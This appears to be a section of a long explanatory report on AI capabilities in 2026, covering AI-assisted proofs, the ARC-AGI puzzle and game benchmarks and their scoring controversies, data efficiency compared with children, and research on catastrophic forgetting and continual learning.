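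People still posed the problems, and they have to check that a Lean proof is about the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also notes that for about 38 of OpenAI's results, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement beforehand. Alpöge also chose the direction of the search. The proofs are therefore little evidence of whether AI can decide which questions are worth asking, and the fact that research agents pursued weak hypotheses suggests that this is a separate skill.

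Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus wrote earlier in 2026 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success in checkable mathematics automatically generalises to everything else. He is right that it isn't automatic, but there is some evidence of partial transfer, because Yin and colleagues' small model got better at open-ended requests after training on mathematics alone. Marcus also complained that nobody knew how many attempts had failed. OpenAI has since said it tried about 4,000 problems. Even so, 372 out of 4,000 is a rough success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

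The hardest question is whether any of the proofs contain a new kind of mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either new mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had linked before. Keating's first impression is that Claude's proof has "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell whether there has been a conceptual breakthrough or a very large use of existing techniques. There is no readable account of the argument yet, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. They may find a new theory in the 17 million lines, or learn that existing techniques can prove much more than anyone thought.

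Physics may provide a clearer case. In October an OpenAI model proved an existence result for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces, by building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official Millennium Prize problem excludes this weak form of existence. The other half of that problem is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the problem, said that there is no similar earlier work to build on and guessed that a proof is "pretty far off". If an AI finds a proof soon, it will be much harder to say that the AI only combined what people already knew.

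## Can current systems learn tasks they have never seen?

The models that have proved new theorems were first trained on a huge amount of mathematics. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to remove that kind of advantage. Each task has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out on the spot, and knowing facts or words doesn't help. He published the first version in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and a yearly competition.

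### Puzzles with coloured grids

The first two versions consist of grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report on the third version. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that the world contains separate objects.

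Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind, much easier than most real ones. Every grid contains a few blue bars, and some of them turn red.

| Grid | Lengths of the bars | Bars that turn red |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 and 5 cells | 5 |
| Example 2 | 2 and 4 cells | 4 |
| Test | 2, 4 and 6 cells | ? |

Most people would turn only the six-cell bar red, because the rule seems to be "colour the longest bar". But "colour every bar longer than three cells" also fits both examples and would turn the four-cell bar red too. As with Marcus's even numbers, the examples don't determine the rule, so a solver needs an inductive bias like the designer's.

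People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 and needs more steps of reasoning. For years, programs did poorly even on the first version. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into the right output.

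Language models that answer without reasoning at length still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, according to the foundation's report. Scores rose in late 2024, when systems began to adapt during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did this by writing out long chains of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Test-time training

Many competition entries adapt in a different way, called test-time training, which changes the network's weights while the program works on a puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The program hides the output of one, has the network predict it from the other two, and uses gradient descent to reduce the error. It then repeats this for each of the other examples. Three examples are very little data, so the program also makes variants by rotating and reflecting all the grids. The eight possible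 orientations turn three training cases into 24, and swapping the colours gives many more. After this short training, the network predicts the puzzle's unknown output.

After test-time training on one puzzle, the program usually restores the network's original weights before starting the next. This erases what the network learned, so test-time training isn't continual learning.

In 2024 the method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA's team had trained its model on large numbers of computer-generated puzzles before the test, so its score doesn't show how much the network learned during it. CompressARC, one of the other 2025 winners, is a clearer example of learning during the test because it starts with random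 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve.

The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. Yi-Chia Chen, a researcher with the Austrian group Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (FinanzNachrichten, 2026). Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

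Symbolic methods can add something that neural networks lack. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver that uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's winning network from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two must have solved partly different puzzles. Both scores are still far below Chen's.

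All these entries are narrow systems built to solve ARC puzzles. They show that a small network can learn a new rule from a few examples if its designers prepared it for that kind of rule. A general model's score should be stronger evidence of the ability to learn unseen tasks, because its developers were supposedly not preparing it for this test.

The foundation doubts that this was true of the leading models. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, so ARC data must have been well represented in its training. That could be an accident, because the public puzzles and many discussions of them are online. But a company could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful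 reasoning, millions of times. The private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones for such practice to help. The foundation believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It has 135 games made by human designers, 25 of them public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for the competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

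The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided numbers, letters, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

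A player can therefore fail in ways that aren't possible in a grid puzzle. It may never try the action that reveals how the game works, or it may understand the controls but pursue the wrong goal.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. Squaring the ratio penalizes models that try everything. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. To save money, the foundation also stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so in a real run this model would be stopped at 50 actions and score zero.

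Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth 5/15, so a model that finishes only the tutorial gets a very low score. The final score is the average over all the games, though people often misread it as the percentage of games solved. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as a human would score only 25%.

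### How good are people at these games?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human baseline in the scoring formula then came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed this in April because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the shortest route impossible, so the second-best player might have been lucky. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level.

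Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The old baseline would be 10 and the new one is 12. A model that takes 20 actions would score 25% under the old baseline and 36% under the new one. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level no longer ruins the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

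The figure of 100% for humans means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the foundation's data for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which overstates human performance.

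Even so, in the spring of 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on games that untrained members of the public won in a few minutes.

### What went wrong in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

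The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to rotate a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus had identified the keys that rotate the bucket and apply paint, but it never combined these actions into a plan, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

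The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. They wasted moves on rules that didn't exist, although their knowledge of other games could have been a useful source of ideas. Marcus would predict roughly this kind of failure outside the training distribution.

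Winning a level did not always help with the next one either. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

When the models failed, Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but moved on to another. The harness may have caused some of this switching, though, because it discarded GPT-5.5's private reasoning after every move.

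### From 7.8% to 100%

In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using a harness that kept its reasoning between moves. The foundation calls this harness a provider adapter because it uses features from the company that provides the model.

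| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1% in November. ARC-AGI-3 remained a hard test for a little over five months, if scores with a provider adapter count, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1.

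### Does the harness or the model deserve the credit?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) started the argument in July. The company had wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple puzzle games. OpenAI found two causes in the standard harness. The harness kept the model's past moves and the short notes written with them but dropped the private reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

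OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is based on comparing OpenAI's figure of 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games, even though the public games are easier. The same article describes a better reason for OpenAI to complain: the foundation may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

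Chollet replied that a harness is unfair if it is designed for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as the foundation reports the settings and the cost. The foundation had good reason to worry about custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one using three public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a variant of one game and 0% on another, compared with 0% on both without it. The strategy that the harness supplied for some games did not carry over to others.

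Retained reasoning is different because it contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports both of Astra's scores, and the foundation plans to publish both for other models. The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
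| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. It also notes that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different harnesses. Both points are right, but the title overstates the harness's role. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol also already had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the easier games, so those settings can't explain Astra's 99.9% on the harder ones. Most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model.

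Oddly, the table shows that with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly measures how well a model has learned to write notes for itself.

The foundation thinks that is reasonable to ask. It argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and that a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human testers did not lose their train of thought after every move, so the provider adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they can't check how Astra reached its answers.

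Better memory can also come from outside the model. Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 competition. Faisal reports that their approach lets a model use code to search a full record of what it has seen and done.

### What Astra did differently

Astra's notes were much more compact than those of earlier models. In its own shorthand, it recorded where objects were, what each control did, and the steps to take, in order. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism and the second is its new length. In May, Opus and GPT-5.5 had identified what single actions did. Astra turned such observations into rules for predicting what would happen next, so it had a working world model of each game.

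In another test, Astra had a harness that let it run code, and it wrote its own software. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found a path, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols, and a check that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this result is weaker evidence of how Astra compares with people.

With the provider adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who never finished the level, so the comparison favors humans. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could win.

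However, the measure counts only moves. A person who tries something to see what happens uses up a move, while a model can first consider hundreds of possibilities without lowering its score. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but probably much more computation.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The run that scored 62.7% cost more, $26,098, because the model had to keep working out the game again, which used more tokens. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished. At their success rate on the public games, that comes to roughly $35 per finished game. The foundation also estimates that the energy a human brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity, but this is an unfair comparison because Astra's price covers far more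 than electricity. Prices for a given level of AI ability have tended to fall quickly, so the tenfold gap between Astra and the human testers may not last.

### Did the companies train for the games?

In its April report, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a domain only when they have enough knowledge of it and have been trained with exact feedback on right and wrong answers. It said human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's results seem to refute the claim about models, because the hidden games require almost no outside knowledge and Astra had never seen them. The results would not refute the claim if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games.

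The foundation warned about this possibility, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. Its official leaderboard is meant for models that nobody has specially prepared, but the foundation can't inspect what a company trains on. Games are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can generate them and check who wins. A company could prepare a model without copying the hidden games, by teaching it to press every key once, note what changes, and look for something that resembles a target.

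The 2026 competition shows that preparation can raise scores substantially. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Chen came second with 71.16%. Both teams built their agents for the benchmark and had to run them offline. In a preview competition the summer before, the best agent scored only 12.58% on three hidden games. That agent was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, so it avoided wasting moves on the others. The foundation's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

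Scores on the older puzzles don't predict scores on the games very well. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 5.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The games also require exploration and memory over hundreds of moves, which the puzzles don't test, so a model could be good at inferring rules and still lose. A sceptic could instead say that these models had practised grid puzzles and their skill did not transfer.

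There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of ARC games, and the foundation's post on Astra reports nothing like Gemini's colour codes. Even if OpenAI did, Astra still had to work out unfamiliar rules and goals in each hidden game. An ability to learn new games is real even if it comes from practice, much as Lake and Baroni's network really did learn to combine unfamiliar words. But such practice would make it less certain that the ability extends far beyond games of this type. Trials outside the benchmark can provide better evidence of that than another leaderboard result.

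### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

In April, Chollet said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. The foundation has since called Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The foundation's main reason is that the games are limited. Unlike the real world, they are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal that someone chose in advance. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People who finished a game typically needed about eight minutes, so even a perfect score is little evidence that a system can learn skills that take people months, such as a trade or a language.

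A low score on a new ARC benchmark is weak evidence against deep learning, because the designers look for tasks that current models can't do, and models learned to do each of the last two sets within about a year and a half. A critic could object that the foundation will always find a reason to say no, since it made games after models solved its puzzles and is now making something else. The foundation replies that its benchmarks are meant to change because they measure the gap that remains between AI and people, which is a sensible way to design tests.

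Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. A program can score a grid puzzle because it has a correct answer, and a game because it has a winning position, but it is much harder to write a program that recognises a good new idea.

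## How does machine learning compare with human learning?

People seem to be more sample-efficient than neural networks, meaning that they need much less data to reach a given level of skill, though how much less depends on what counts as data. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

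### Words heard and tokens read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on their surroundings, or between 6 and 60 million by the age of five. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have heard or read 400 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is about 200,000 times as many words as a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard, and about two million times as many as one in a quiet home.

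Llama 3 also learned to program and knows far more facts than any five-year-old, so the ratio exaggerates the difference. A fairer test is to give a network a child's amount of language and see what it learns. Researchers have done this since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition in which models may train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of its main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

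Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, so the gap in everyday grammar is small. However, the models had some help that children don't get. Most train on the same text several times, and a third of the best model's training data was written by a larger language model.

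Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would give "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children seldom hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they learn the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with knowledge of how grammar works. Small models do barely better than chance on questions like this, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million doesn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky, but add that this doesn't prove him right. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the challenge, put more weight on how much grammar the models did learn from a human-scale amount of text.

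For AGI, a bigger problem is that models this small can't learn reliably from their prompts. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test the entries by prompting them, but found that they had been trained on too little data for robust in-context learning. Induction heads, the simple pattern-copying circuits behind some of that ability, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who has heard perhaps a hundredth as much language can learn a new board game at school. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on recordings of individual children's surroundings and found that the models improved acceptably at grammar but less well at meaning and knowledge of the world.

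Children also get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports of the words that 1,841 young children said. In simplified form, it is:

odds that a child says a given word = constant × age^κ

The odds are the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. If κ (kappa) were 1, each hour of listening would count equally, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. At κ = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^11, or about 2,000. Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, measured their progress by amount of data instead of age, and got κ values of around 1.

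Part of this difference comes from toddlers' physical development, since their brains mature and they get better at pronouncing words. The models were also tiny. A leading model can use an invented word correctly after seeing one definition in its prompt, so networks can become fast learners of words too, though they seem to need billions of words first.

### Does sight make up the difference?

Yann LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of a child's data. In a debate that The Decoder reported, he said that a large language model trains on roughly 30 trillion words, and that a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10^14 bytes, through the optic nerve. He put the nerve's capacity at 20 megabytes per second, but at that rate a child awake for 12 hours a day would take in about 1.3 × 10^15 bytes by the age of four, more than ten times his total. His total fits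 a rate of about 2 megabytes per second. At either rate, the child has had at least as much raw data as the model.

Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes of visual data, at 20 megabytes per second, and learns almost nothing. Blind children learn to talk and reason without visual data, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

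Adding pictures has not helped small language models much so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. But few teams entered, and captioned photos are not much like what a child experiences. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues at New York University had more success with about 60 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. Their network learned to match words such as "ball" to pictures without any built-in knowledge of language. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024), Lake says that "we can get more with just learning than commonly thought".

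Another reply is that evolution did part of the training. Natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network usually starts with random weights. If we counted our ancestors' experience as training data, people might not look like efficient learners.

Evolution could pass on only limited information through the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and has to describe the whole body. The weights of a large language model take up hundreds of gigabytes. Genes can therefore supply the brain's initial wiring, its learning rules and a tendency to notice certain things, but not a store of facts comparable to a trained model's. So evolution's contribution is more like a good network design, with a useful inductive bias, than like pretraining. If so, researchers might be able to find a design that needs far less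 data, and it might not be very complicated.

### What infants start with

Some psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke at Harvard, think infants start with core knowledge, a few basic systems for thinking about objects, agents and number. The evidence comes mostly from how long babies look at things. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage. A screen then hid it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll, as if they had expected two. In other experiments, infants look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another, or when a hand that has repeatedly reached for one toy reaches for a different one. But five-month-olds have already had a lot of experience, so these results don't prove the knowledge is innate.

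In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed the ingredients they thought machines would need to learn and think like people. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite. A DeepMind network had practised it for about 924 hours and still did much worse than people who had practised for two hours. The last column of the table gives my reading of the evidence by late 2026.

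| Ingredient | Example in people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Expecting a cup to fall off a table | Partly: good at some video tests, poor at handling objects |
| Intuitive psychology | Knowing that someone will look for keys where they left them | Largely, in written stories |
| Compositionality | Using a new word in new sentences | Largely, as in long proofs |
| Causal models | Working out what a lever does | Yes in ARC-AGI-3, less clear elsewhere |
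| Learning to learn | Picking up a second card game faster than the first | Yes, within the context window |
| Quick judgement combined with planning | Spotting a good chess move, then checking it | Yes, as in AlphaZero's network and search |

A network has learned some physics by watching videos. In 2025, researchers at Meta tested V-JEPA, a model trained to predict abstract representations of the missing parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. On one set of clips, it picked out the impossible one 98% of the time, while the multimodal language models they tested did little better than chance. So a network can learn that objects continue to exist without innate knowledge of objects.

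In 2025, language models could solve math olympiad problems and still miscount the objects in a picture. They had probably learned arithmetic from text, whereas infants can tell two dolls from one long before they know any number words.

Lake and his co-authors required only that a system have the ingredients, not that engineers build them in. By that standard, current models have many of the ingredients but acquired them in an odd order. Tenenbaum says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that people "start out intelligent at simple things" and build on them, while AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart. A person who can prove theorems can certainly count dolls, but we have to check whether a model that can prove theorems can also count dolls.

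### Why new training overwrites old skills

People can learn Spanish without forgetting how to cook, but a neural network can lose an old skill when it trains on a new one. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The single-weight model of flat prices shows how this happens. It has learned from one city that *w* = 4, or 4,000 euros per square metre. It now trains only on flats from a second city, where the right value is 2. The table gives the model's error, in thousands of euros, for a 50-square-metre flat in each city, and the step size is the same as before.

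| Training steps in the second city | *w* | Error in second city | Error in first city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

The loss includes only flats from the second city, so gradient descent doesn't correct predictions for the first city as they get worse. Even in a larger network, training on the second city can ruin predictions for the first if predictions for both cities depend on any of the same weights.

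The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. Other methods slow down changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, or add new weights for each new task. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which a small amount of replay and a suitable schedule of step sizes let models with up to 10 billion parameters learn new collections of text with almost no loss on the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitating examples. Sometimes a model that seems to have forgotten an old task still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it, and can recover quickly.

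Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in toy models. That is too pessimistic for developers who still have the old data and the budget to retrain on some of it. It is closer to true for a model that has to learn from its work as it happens. The brain seems to handle this problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

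Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and their colleagues trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of picture. Accuracy on each new task fell from nearly 90% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. Many units had stopped responding to any input, and the weights had grown large, which made them slow to adjust. The networks kept learning when the researchers used continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values.

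Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But the *Nature* experiments measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones. The experiments also used networks far smaller than leading language models.

### Notes instead of new weights

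Because their weights are fixed, agents in 2026 save what they learn as notes. Suppose an agent at an accounting firm finds that one client's invoices list the tax twice, and it saves a note about this to a file. When the client sends another invoice a month later, the harness searches the saved notes for relevant ones and puts the best matches into the context window, a step called retrieval. The model can then account for the duplicate tax, although its weights have not changed. On a long job, the harness also replaces old parts of the record with summaries. Some agents save whole procedures or pieces of code as reusable skills.

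This fails if the search misses the note or the summary leaves out the relevant detail. It also works only for lessons that the agent can put into words.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, mostly on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the method rewrote the instructions for biology. The most stable method retrained the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version. With this method, the model ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

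That method did badly when facts changed. The experimenters used monthly copies of Wikipedia to teach the model new facts, then checked whether it still knew the facts that hadn't changed. With that method, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instructions taught the changed facts best, and the score on unchanged ones fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26. No method was best on every test, and larger models may behave differently.

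In a more realistic test, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, however, every method's success rate was close to zero.

Researchers are also trying to make the distinction between notes and weights less sharp. Google's Nested Learning divides a network into parts that update at different speeds, a little like the brain's two systems. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that Google's results do not resolve forgetting. He adds that companies might not want models that keep learning, because customers trust a model partly for behaving the same today as it did yesterday. In November 2026, NYU Center for Data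 Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* described a world model that adapts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but the published results don't show that yet.

I think keeping notes counts as learning for the system as a whole, because the agent at the accounting firm does better as a result of its experience, and the improvement lasts. But it is only one kind of learning. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, got steadily better at tracing a star in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having practised. By contrast, an agent that keeps notes can look up what happened last week, but last week's practice has not made it any more skilled.

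### Moravec's paradox and the need for a body

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought only recently.

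The paradox still describes 2026 quite well. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that nine leading models controlling a simulated humanoid failed to get any laundry into a washing machine. But a shortage of training data would be a simpler explanation than evolution. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of the forces in someone's fingers as they fold a shirt. If this is the reason, the gap should shrink as companies collect more data from robots. The paradox also has exceptions. Recognising faces is easy for people and now for computers, while some intellectual tasks, such as forecasting wars, remain hard for both.

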